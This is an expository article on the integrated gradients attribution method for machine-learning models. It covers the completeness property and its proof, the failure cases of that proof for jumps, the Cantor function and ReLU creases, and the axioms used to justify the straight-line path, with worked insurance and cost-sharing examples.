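# Integrated gradients and completeness: feature contributions that sum to the change in a model's output

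## What it means to attribute one prediction to its features

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for a reference input chosen by the user. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for neural networks. The mathematics is older and comes from economics, where it was used to divide shared costs.

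### The basic terms

A model here is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. For example, an insurer might use a model to set car premiums. The features are the quantities that describe a driver, such as annual mileage and past claims. One driver's values for all the features form the input, x, and the premium is the output, F(x). The function may be a one-line formula or a neural network with millions of learned weights, as long as we can compute its slope.

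That slope is the gradient. For each feature, it is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If one more mile a year adds two cents to the premium, the gradient for mileage at that point is 0.02.

Some models sort inputs into classes instead of returning an amount. For example, a lender's model might sort applicants into those who will repay and those who will default. Such a classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. An attribution explains a single number, so the user has to choose a class and either its logit or its probability. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, uses the logit. Sundararajan and colleagues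 wrote their definition for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1.

An attribution gives each feature of one input, x, a number for its contribution to the model's output. If the model sets car insurance premiums, an attribution explains one driver's premium, not the insurer's pricing in general. Saying that two past claims added 300 dollars to the premium compares the driver with someone who had no claims. The baseline, x', makes this comparison explicit by providing a reference value for every feature. The attribution then divides the difference between the two outputs, F(x) − F(x'), among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that when people blame a cause, they always have some idea of what would have happened without it.

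### Linear models and the trouble with nonlinear ones

Suppose a car insurance premium is 200 dollars, plus 0.02 dollars per mile and 150 dollars per claim. A driver with 12,000 miles and two claims pays 740 dollars, while a baseline driver with 10,000 miles and no claims pays 400. The extra mileage accounts for 40 dollars of the 340-dollar difference (0.02 × 2,000), and the claims account for the other 300 (150 × 2). The division is straightforward because the model is linear. Each feature contributes its weight times its difference from the baseline, or its weight times its value when the baseline is zero.

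A feature's weight describes the effect of a small change in that feature, which is different from how much the feature contributes to the total. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy model of capital after ten years, in which each dollar in one investment becomes 1.05 dollars and each dollar in another becomes 10. Anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the weights and pick the second investment. But an investor who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 come from the first.

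When features interact, there is no longer an obvious way to divide a change in the output among them. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the product of the amount it buys, the unit price and the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. If the price changes first, while the other two still have their old values, it adds 44. If it changes last, it adds 82.5. In both cases the three contributions sum to 86. Because the quantities multiply one another, part of the rise is due to them jointly, and splitting that part requires a rule that the function itself does not provide.

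### Gradient times input

The simplest rule, gradient times input, treats the model as linear, with the gradient at the input x as its weights. It multiplies each feature's value by the gradient for that feature. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found that this product showed which pixels mattered to an image classifier much better than the gradient alone. They also interpreted it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if one set the input to zero.

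Zero is therefore a hidden baseline, and not always a sensible one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests attribution methods on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of equations that behaves chaotically, as the weather does. With a zero baseline in the system's original coordinates, the attributions explain how the forecast differs from the network's output for a state the system never visits.

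For a linear model the estimate is exact. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, on a linear model, every attribution method that meets three common conditions gives exactly gradient times input. Such methods differ only on nonlinear models, where the gradient at a single point can mislead badly. Sun and Sundararajan applied this estimate to the firm's spending, multiplying each quantity's change by the gradient at the final values. This gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, a total of 130.5, but spending rose by only 86. Gradients at the initial values give 1, 44 and 2, a total of only 47. The estimate can also attribute almost nothing to a feature if the output has levelled off by the time the feature reaches its input value.

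### The formula for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with an average over many. For feature i,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The first factor, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, is the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. If the two are equal, the feature gets an attribution of zero, whatever its gradient.

The integral is the average of the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from the baseline x' to the input x. The expression x' + α(x − x') gives the points on that line. It equals the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1, and at α = 0.5 every feature is halfway between its two values. Integrating over α gives the mean because α covers an interval of length one. In the insurance case, the average gradient is in dollars per mile or dollars per claim. Multiplying it by the change in miles or claims gives an attribution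 in dollars, so one can compare mileage with claims directly.

If the model is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the formula gives weight times distance. The firm's spending is not linear, so the gradient for the price climbs from 4 to 7.5 along the line from the old quarter to the new one, averaging about 5.67. Multiplying that average by the price change of 11 gives 62.3. The same calculation gives 8.6 for the amount and 15.1 for the exchange rate, and the three add up to 86, the total change in spending. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The price's share lies between the 44 it got when it moved first and the 82.5 it got when it moved last. The share still comes from a rule, but this rule does not require putting the changes in order.

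Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a sanity check on how attributions account for the model's output. They consider it most clearly desirable when people use the score as a quantity, not just to pick the top class. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. A customer who disputes a $340 surcharge will want contributions that add up to $340.

### From shared costs to neural networks

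The averaging idea goes back to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, which studied how much each group of players adds to the whole in games with so many players that no single one has any influence. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Billera, Heath and Raanan first applied the theory in practice, in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978). Cornell University had to recover the cost of its telephone service from a large number of small users, at rates that were fair and that covered the whole bill, which is the same requirement as completeness.

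Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) explain these prices intuitively in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*. If production grows from nothing to the full order, with all products in fixed proportion, each product's price is the average of its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) along the way.

Their shipping example shows why averaging marginal costs is useful. Two depots hold 20 units each, and two destinations need 20 units each. Shipping a unit from the near depot costs 10 to destination A and 15 to destination B; from the far depot it costs 1,000 and 1,500. The cheapest plan supplies B from the near depot and A from the far one, for a total of 20,300. Billing each destination for its own shipments would charge A 20,000 of this, although A is cheaper to serve from either depot. The alternative is to average each destination's marginal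 cost as both orders grow together from zero to 20 units. For the first half, the near depot can supply both destinations, and the marginal costs are 10 for A and 15 for B. After that they jump to 1,000 and 1,005. The averages are 505 per unit for A and 510 for B, and charging these for all 40 units covers the 20,300 exactly.

Price times quantity becomes the formula for integrated gradients when features replace products, the model's output replaces the cost, and the baseline replaces zero production. Sun and Sundararajan did much of this in 2011. They let the variables move between any two states, whereas cost sharing had always started from zero, and they allowed negative shares. They applied the method to quantities such as an advertiser's weekly spending, and assumed the function was known exactly rather than learned from data. In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan extended the method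 to learned functions. Mathematically this was a small step, since a trained network is also a fixed function with computable gradients.

### Early and current uses

Sundararajan and colleagues tried integrated gradients on five networks. One recognises objects in photographs. Using a black image as the baseline, they judged that integrated gradients picked out the distinctive parts of the object better than gradient times input did. Another network grades diabetic eye disease from retinal images. Its attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions, and were positive around the lesions' edges and negative inside them. In a translation system, the German "und" was attributed mostly to the English "and", and "morgen" to "morning".

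The results were more mixed for a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. In the attributions, "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as one would hope, and "total number" appeared to be another trigger. But the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer, presumably because the network had learned a chance correlation.

The fifth application was to chemistry, where networks predict whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In a network of a different design, W1N2, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. An atom's surroundings ought to matter, so the researchers examined the architecture. They found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with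 the information about pairs, which made all atoms of the same type with the same number of each type of bond contribute identically.

The chemistry case is the best evidence of the five. The other four rest largely on people finding an attribution reasonable. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a strange attribution may come from a strange model or a faulty method, but with W1N2 they could check their suspicion against the network's design.

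The method is still used nearly a decade later, particularly in the sciences. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) applies it to a network that detects places where fast solar wind runs into slower wind ahead of it. The researchers chose it for its completeness, and because SHAP, a popular alternative, would have taken too much computation on long sequences of measurements. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of graph-based models of the Earth system, uses the climatological mean of each input field as the baseline, so an attribution accounts for the difference between a particular forecast and the model's output for average conditions.

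## Completeness: why the contributions sum to the change in output

Completeness is a statement about all the attributions taken together. If the model is regular enough, then for any input x and baseline x',

IG₁(x) + IG₂(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = F(x) − F(x')

where n is the number of features. The property also has other names. Ancona and colleagues list "summation to delta", which comes from work on another attribution method, DeepLIFT, and "efficiency", which comes from cooperative game theory. The proof takes four steps of ordinary calculus, and two of them rest on assumptions that some models break.

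### The proof

The first step is to follow the output along the path. Write g(α) for the model's output a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input:

g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x'))

Then g(0) is the output at the baseline, g(1) is the output at the input, and the change in output is g(1) − g(0). g is a function of one variable, however many features the model has.

The second step finds the slope of this curve. As α increases, all the features move at once, feature i at the rate xᵢ − x'ᵢ. By the chain rule, each feature changes the output at a rate equal to its own speed times its gradient, and these effects add up:

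g'(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Here the gradient is evaluated at the point x' + α(x − x'). The joint effects that made the firm's spending hard to divide also drop out, because over a very small step a joint effect is a product of two very small changes, which is negligible compared with the separate effects.

In the third step, the fundamental theorem of calculus recovers the total change in g from its slope:

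g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα

The last step puts the formula for the slope into this integral. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and the distance xᵢ − x'ᵢ does not depend on α, so it can move outside:

F(x) − F(x') = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

Each term on the right is the integrated gradient of one feature. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the same proof in three lines, using the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals. The left side depends only on the two endpoints, so a different path would give the same total but usually divide it differently among the features.

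### A product of two features

For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 6 at the input (2, 3). At a fraction α of the way along the path, the features are at (2α, 3α), so the output is g(α) = 6α².

The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is 3α. It averages 1.5 along the path, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 also gives 3. The two contributions add up to 6.

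Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the end of the path, where it is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first feature and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second, a total of 12 for an output of 6. With a zero baseline, the gradient-times-input contributions add up to g'(1), the slope at the end of the curve g. The total is too large because the curve gets steeper along the path, so its final slope is 12 while its average slope is 6.

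The equal split follows from a general rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that when the output is a product of powers of the features' distances from the baseline, integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents. For x₁²x₂ at the same input, the output is 12, of which x₁ gets 8 and x₂ gets 4. Gradient times input gives 24 and 12, which sum to three times the output. In their example, the first feature has an exponent of 100 and the second has an exponent of 1, so the first gets 100/101 of the output. They consider this equitable because the calculation multiplies by the first feature 100 times and by the second once.

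This rule does not depend on the features' relative sizes. At (2, 3000), the product is 6,000 and each feature gets 3,000, even though the second feature changed 1,500 times as much as the first.

### Models with jumps

The third step of the proof assumes that integrating a function's slope gives the change in the function. This is false for a step function. Suppose a model returns 0 when a feature is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, and the feature goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. A single point adds nothing to an integral, so the attribution is 0 even though the output rises by 1.

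Many models in commercial use have this shape. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, such as whether an applicant earns more than 40,000 dollars, and returns a fixed number for each combination of results. The sum of hundreds of trees is still flat between thresholds. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (*Generalized Integrated Gradients*, 2019) faced this problem at ZestFinance, a company working on loan underwriting, where a scoring system may combine trees with neural networks.

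They solve this by cutting the path at the jumps. Between jumps, they integrate the gradient as usual. At each jump, they assign the full change in output to the feature whose threshold the path crosses. If the path crosses thresholds for several features at the same point, a further rule divides the jump among them. The contributions then sum to the output difference again, but the method needs a list of the model's thresholds, whereas ordinary integrated gradients needs only gradients.

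### A gap in the original condition

Sundararajan and colleagues exclude step functions by requiring the model to be continuous everywhere and differentiable "almost everywhere", which means that the points where it is not differentiable have a total size of zero, such as zero length on a line or zero area in a plane. A classic counterexample shows that this condition is not sufficient for completeness.

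The Cantor function rises from 0 to 1 as its argument goes from 0 to 1. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, 1/4 on the middle third of the left-hand piece and 3/4 on the middle third of the right-hand piece, and the construction continues in the same way on the pieces that remain. The flat stretches added at each step have total lengths of 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, which add up to 1, the length of the whole interval, yet the function has no jumps. *Shape Analysis, Lebesgue Integration and Absolute Continuity Connections* (2019) explains that the derivative is zero at every point outside the Cantor set, which is the set of points left after all the middle thirds are removed. A model that computed this function would meet the 2017 condition, but its one feature would get an attribution of 0 even though the output changed by 1.

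The same work states that, for any function that never decreases, the integral of the derivative can be less than the total rise but cannot exceed it. According to *The Search for the Primitive*, a continuous function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere must be constant if it is differentiable at all but countably many points. This theorem does not apply to the Cantor function because the Cantor set is uncountable.

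A stronger condition, Lipschitz continuity, guarantees that the integral of the slope equals the change in output. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. The Cantor function does not meet this condition. It climbs 1/16 over the first 1/81 of the interval, an average slope of about 5, and the average slope grows without limit as the stretch gets shorter.

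Neural networks used in practice do not have this problem. Their most common building block is the ReLU, which returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums consists of finitely many flat facets, so the output never changes faster than it does on the steepest one. In *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2020) prove that a broader class of functions is Lipschitz on any bounded region. This class includes continuous functions that switch between finitely many formulas, provided that the formulas and the rules for switching use only arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, and that each formula is defined for every possible input. The Cantor function therefore reveals a flaw in the wording of the completeness theorem, but it is unlikely to appear in a trained model.

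### Paths along a crease

Another problem that can arise with real networks is that the gradient may not exist anywhere on the path. A Lipschitz function of two features has a gradient almost everywhere in the plane, but the points without one can still fill a whole line, because a line has no area.

The chain rule in the second step does not apply to F = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two features, when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The gradient is 1 for the smaller feature and 0 for the larger one, but neither feature has a gradient where the two are equal, and they are equal at every point on the path. The output still rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, so g is a straight line with a slope of 1.

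Machine-learning libraries return a gradient even at a corner, where the derivative is undefined. They compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program and uses a fixed convention at corners. When Bolte and Pauwels tested TensorFlow at zero, it returned a slope of 0 for the ReLU, 1 for the same function rewritten as ReLU(−t) + t, and 1/2 for the average of the two versions.

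The minimum behaves in the same way. If a programmer writes it as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the computed gradient on the crease is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₂ gets the whole output difference. Writing it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives the whole difference to x₁, and averaging the two programs gives each feature half. More extreme splits are also possible. The two versions of the ReLU always have the same value, so subtracting one from the other gives zero everywhere, but TensorFlow assigns the resulting expression a slope of 1 at t = 0. Adding five times this expression to the first program, with t = x₁ − x₂, leaves the function unchanged but changes the attributions to 5 for x₁ and −4 for x₂.

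All of these splits add up to 1. Both features move at the same speed along this path, so the two gradient values must add up to the slope of g. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) proves a general result for a broad class of gradient conventions, including those that automatic differentiation produces. At almost every point of a curve, any gradient value that the convention allows gives the correct rate of change along the curve. Their 2020 paper shows that the gradients returned by software therefore integrate to the output difference along any straight segment. The rate of change along the curve determines only the gradient's component in that direction, while the split also depends on the components perpendicular to the curve.

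This is an exception to the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that gradient-based attributions depend only on the function, not on its implementation. It can happen in ordinary use. Two neighbouring pixels of the same brightness stay equal along the path from a black baseline, so if a layer takes the larger of the two, the whole path lies on a crease, where that layer's gradient is undefined.

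Lundstrom and Razaviyayn discuss the maximum of two features between the same endpoints and conclude that integrated gradients does not exist there. They state their theorems only for combinations of input, baseline and model for which the integral exists. An earlier paper, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022), extends the theory to networks with ReLU and maximum layers, provided that creases take up none of the path's length. This condition still allows the path to cross a crease at a single point.

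When this condition holds, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that smoothing gives the same attributions. They replace each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, compute the attributions, and take the limit as the rounding shrinks to zero. For the minimum, smoothing either of the first two programs gives each feature an attribution of one half. This seems a sensible way to break the tie, although the theorem does not cover paths along a crease.

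### What the identity implies and leaves open

Completeness implies that when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature gets the entire change in output, because every other feature has a distance of zero and therefore an attribution of zero. If a driver matches the baseline in everything except past claims and pays 300 dollars more, past claims get an attribution of 300 dollars, however complicated the model is. Sundararajan and colleagues require a weaker property, sensitivity(a), which says that if one feature differs and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Gradient times input can violate sensitivity(a) when the output is flat at the input.

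They also write that completeness implies sensitivity(a), a claim Lundstrom and colleagues correct. The argument also needs unchanged features to get no credit. Integrated gradients guarantees this through the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ, but other complete methods may not. Take the product x₁x₂ again, with (0, 1) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input. Only x₁ differs between them, and the output rises by 1. Now take a path that lowers x₂ to 0, raises x₁ to 1, and then returns x₂ to 1. The output stays at 0 until the last step, when only x₂ is changing. Integrating along this path credits x₂ with the whole rise and x₁ with nothing, so the attribution is complete but fails sensitivity(a).

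When several features change, completeness constrains the individual attributions very little, because it is a single equation however many features there are. Sarpong and Commey note that, if the outputs differ, it guarantees only that at least one attribution is non-zero. For the product at (2, 3), the attribution pairs (3, 3), (6, 0) and (100, −94) all satisfy it. For an image with 10,000 pixels, one could choose 9,999 attributions at random and adjust the last to make the total right. A method that always gave the whole output difference to the first feature would be complete for every model.

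Completeness puts the attributions in the same units as the output and fixes their sum. The meaning of an individual attribution comes from the rest of the method, including the path, since the rule that favours the first feature also satisfies completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore credit completeness with too much when they say that it gives meaning to an attribution's size, as the amount a feature contributed, and to its sign, as whether the feature raised or lowered the output.

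The identity also does not apply to subsets of features. Ancona and colleagues define a stricter property, sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of any n features to add up to the fall in output from resetting those features to the baseline. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features. In the product example, resetting both features lowers the output by 6, which matches 3 + 3. But resetting x₁ alone also lowers it by 6, while its attribution is only 3. Attributions give one number per feature, so they cannot represent interactions between features. Ancona and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, like the other methods they compare, satisfies sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

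Still, a fixed total helps catch mistakes, though not a wrong split that has the right total. Merrill and colleagues illustrate integrated gradients with the function sin(x + y) between the points (0.5, 1) and (7, 3), and report contributions of −0.8 and −0.27. These add up to −1.07, but the function falls by 1.54, from about 1.00 to −0.54. The correct contributions are −1.18 and −0.36.

### Positive and negative contributions that cancel

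The contributions sum to the net change in output, so large contributions with opposite signs can produce a small change. The linear insurance model from earlier charges 200 dollars plus 0.02 per mile and 150 per claim. If the baseline driver now has 10,000 miles and two claims, the baseline price is 700 dollars. A driver with 25,500 miles and no claims pays 710. Mileage contributes +310 dollars and the absence of claims contributes −300, for a net change of 10.

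As percentages of the difference, the contributions are 3,100% for mileage and −3,000% for claims. If the driver covers 1,000 miles less, the premium falls to 690 dollars and the difference becomes −10 dollars. The mileage still adds 290 dollars, but its percentage is now −2,900%. At 25,000 miles the two premiums are equal, so the percentages are undefined, although the contributions are still defined, at +300 and −300 dollars. Dividing by the whole premium instead of the difference avoids these swings, but the percentages then add up to the difference's share of the premium, about 1.4% for the driver with the 710-dollar premium, instead of 100%.

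| Driver's mileage | Output difference | Mileage | Claims | Mileage as % of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,500 | +10 | +310 | −300 | 3,100% |
| 25,000 | 0 | +300 | −300 | undefined |
| 24,500 | −10 | +290 | −300 | −2,900% |

Percentages work well when nearly all the contributions have the same sign and the baseline output is close to zero. Otherwise it is safer to report contributions in the units of the output, with separate totals for the positive and negative ones. Summing contributions over a group of features can also hide cancellation. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of a molecule's score, but this was a net figure for the group, and individual pairs may have had much larger positive and negative contributions.

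Negative contributions often come from features that really do lower the model's output. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, starting with those that had the lowest attributions, the network's score for the digit went up. But in Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, they found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of a pixel's effect. Over thousands of pixels, such errors can produce large positive and negative totals that mostly cancel. For example, 5,020 pixels at +0.01 and 4,980 at −0.01 add up to 0.4. Completeness holds exactly whether or not the individual signs are right.

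Positive and negative effects can also cancel within one feature. Suppose premiums fall with age until 50 and then rise, so that drivers of 25 and 75 pay the same. With the younger driver as the baseline and everything else equal, the gradient for age is negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second, and it averages zero. Age therefore gets an attribution of zero, which correctly reflects the equal premiums of these two drivers, even though the model's premium for a 50-year-old is much lower.

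## The choice of path and the axioms that favour the straight line

Every path from the baseline to the input gives attributions with the same total, so completeness cannot explain why integrated gradients uses a straight line. The argument for the straight line relies on axioms, which are further properties that an attribution method should have for every model. The original argument had gaps, and the theorems that fill them need extra assumptions.

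### Path methods

A path γ gives each feature a value γᵢ(α) for every α from 0 to 1, starting at the baseline and ending at the input. The path method for γ gives feature i the attribution

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(α)) / ∂xᵢ] × γᵢ'(α) dα

Here γᵢ'(α) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. On the straight line this rate is always xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so it factors out of the integral and the formula becomes integrated gradients.

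The completeness proof still holds when γᵢ'(α) replaces the constant speed xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x') for any path, under the same smoothness conditions. The speed of travel along the path doesn't affect the attributions, because doubling the speed over a stretch doubles γᵢ'(α) but halves the range of α that covers it.

The attributions depend on the path. For F = x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 3), x₁ has an attribution of 0 if it moves first, because its gradient is the current value of x₂, which is still 0. Then x₂ moves a distance of 3 with a gradient of 2, so its attribution is 6. The attributions are (6, 0) if x₂ moves first and (3, 3) along the straight line. The curved path (2α, 3α²), on which x₂ increases slowly at first, gives (2, 4).

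For two features, changing the path shifts credit from one feature to the other. By Green's theorem, the amount shifted is the integral of the mixed second derivative, ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, over the region between the two paths. This derivative measures how much one feature's gradient depends on the other feature. For x₁x₂ it equals 1 everywhere, so the shift is the area of the region. The triangle between the straight line and the path that moves x₁ first has an area of 3, which is the difference between the attributions (3, 3) and (0, 6). If the features do not interact, the mixed derivative is zero and every path gives the same attributions, so the choice of path only determines how interactions are divided between features.

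Paths that double back can produce odd attributions. One clockwise lap around the rectangle with corners (0, 0) and (2, 3), followed by the straight line, gives attributions of (9, −3), and a second lap changes them to (15, −9). Both pairs still add up to 6. Monotone paths rule out such laps because each feature moves only from its baseline value towards its input value.

### Five axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues use the first four axioms below, and proportionality comes from the literature on cost sharing.

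| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Models with the same output for every input get the same attributions. | 2x and x + x get the same attribution. |
| Dummy, or sensitivity(b) | A feature that never affects the output gets zero. | If premiums ignore a car's colour, colour gets 0 dollars. |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of attributions. | If mileage gets 40 dollars in one model and 60 in another, it gets 50 in their average. |
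| Symmetry | Features that one can swap without changing the model get equal attributions if their input values are equal and their baseline values are equal. | For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (2, 2), each feature gets 2. |
| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values. | For (x₁ + x₂)² at (1, 3), the features get 4 and 12. |

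Integrating gradients along any path chosen without regard to the model satisfies the dummy and linearity axioms, because a feature with no influence has a gradient of zero and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. It also satisfies implementation invariance, except along the creases described earlier. A path that adapts to the model's gradients, as in the variant Guided IG, can break linearity because the paths for two models and for their sum may differ.

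Fewer paths satisfy symmetry and proportionality. The path that moves x₁ first fails both, giving (0, 4) in the symmetry example and (1, 15) in the proportionality example. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain proportionality with investors whose joint return depends only on the total invested, so each should receive a share in proportion to what they put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this seems less natural for machine-learning models, where the features may be as different as mileage and past claims.

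### The same function, two networks

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divide a fixed total among the features, but they pass credit backwards through the network one layer at a time. Sarpong and Commey describe the basic LRP rule as dividing a neuron's credit among its inputs in proportion to what each adds to the neuron's weighted sum. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's value at the input with its value at the baseline. For a ReLU, its simplest rule multiplies the credit by the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in the sum that goes into it.

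Sundararajan and colleagues show with two small networks that the result can depend on the implementation:

- Network A computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).
- Network B computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The networks compute the same function and differ only in where they subtract 1. If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. If x₁ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks return 0.

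At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. In network A, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 1/2. The first feature raises that sum by 3 and the second lowers it by 1, which gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, the sum rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The first feature raises the sum by 2, because the inner ReLU is flat until x₁ reaches 1, and the second still lowers it by 1. The attributions are therefore 2 and −1. LRP gives the same two pairs if it assigns nothing to the constants. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because the gradient is zero on the first half of the path and (1, −1) on the second half.

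Sundararajan and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's different treatment of networks A and B to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but not in general for ratios of finite changes. The inequality they give as an example is wrong, because the change in the single intermediate quantity cancels, making the two sides equal. The problem arises when a neuron combines several inputs. DeepLIFT in effect replaces each ReLU with a straight line between its values at the baseline and at the input. Network A has its bend in the outer ReLU and network B has one in the inner ReLU for x₁, so DeepLIFT straightens different parts of the same function.

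This matters if attributions are meant to describe the function. Two training runs can end with different weights that compute the same function, and it would be strange for a customer's explanation to depend on which run the insurer kept.

### The argument for the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues first argue that only path methods satisfy the basic axioms, and then use symmetry to choose the path.

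Sundararajan and colleagues base their claim about path methods on a theorem that the economist Eric Friedman published in 2004. Friedman studied rules for dividing the cost of a project among participants with different demands. Suppose that a rule divides the whole cost, charges each participant for the sum of two cost functions what it would charge for the two separately, and charges nothing to anyone whose demand never affects the cost. Friedman proved that such a rule must be a weighted average of monotone path methods, where the weights do not depend on the cost function. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to neural networks and concluded that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

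"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" selects the straight line by showing that any path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that leaves the diagonal violates symmetry for some function. If x₁ is ahead of x₂ on some stretch of the path, the paper constructs a symmetric function that behaves like a product on that stretch and is flat elsewhere. The feature that lags behind, x₂, then gets the larger attribution, although the two features play identical roles. Even the plain product x₁x₂ shows this on the path (α, α²), where x₁ gets 1/3 and x₂ gets 2/3.

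"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that the symmetry axiom singles out the straight line only among individual paths. An average over several paths can satisfy all the same axioms, and the Shapley value is one such average. The paper's remaining reasons for preferring a single path are practical, such as that it takes much less computation.

### Gaps in the argument

Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks. Friedman assumed a smooth cost function that never falls when a demand rises, a baseline of zero, and cost shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall when an input rises and may not be smooth, its baseline can be any input, and its attributions can be negative.

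Their counterexample uses the function x₁x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The move across adds 1 to the attribution for x₁, and the move down subtracts 1 from the attribution for x₂, so the attributions are (1, −1). This method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. On every monotone path between the same points, x₂ stays at 0 and both features get zero, so no average over monotone paths can produce (1, −1). The 2017 claim is therefore false if "path methods" means monotone ones, as it does in Friedman's theorem.

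Sundararajan and colleagues mention monotone paths but do not require monotonicity in their formal definition. Friedman's proof does not cover paths that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths when such paths are allowed. They restrict the question to paths of bounded length, because an average over paths with more and more laps may not converge.

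To repair the original claim, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The path in the counterexample violates this axiom because it gives a feature a negative attribution even though x₁x₂ never falls in the region the path crosses. The new axiom replaces implementation invariance, which their definition of an attribution method already includes. They then prove that, at least for smooth models, the methods that satisfy the revised axioms are exactly the averages of attributions along monotone paths.

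The proof turns the attribution problem into one that Friedman's theorem covers. It shifts and reflects the features so that the baseline becomes zero and every feature increases from there. It then adds a linear function steep enough that the total never decreases. Non-decreasing positivity ensures that the attributions for this total are not negative, so the theorem applies. By linearity, the linear function can then be subtracted.

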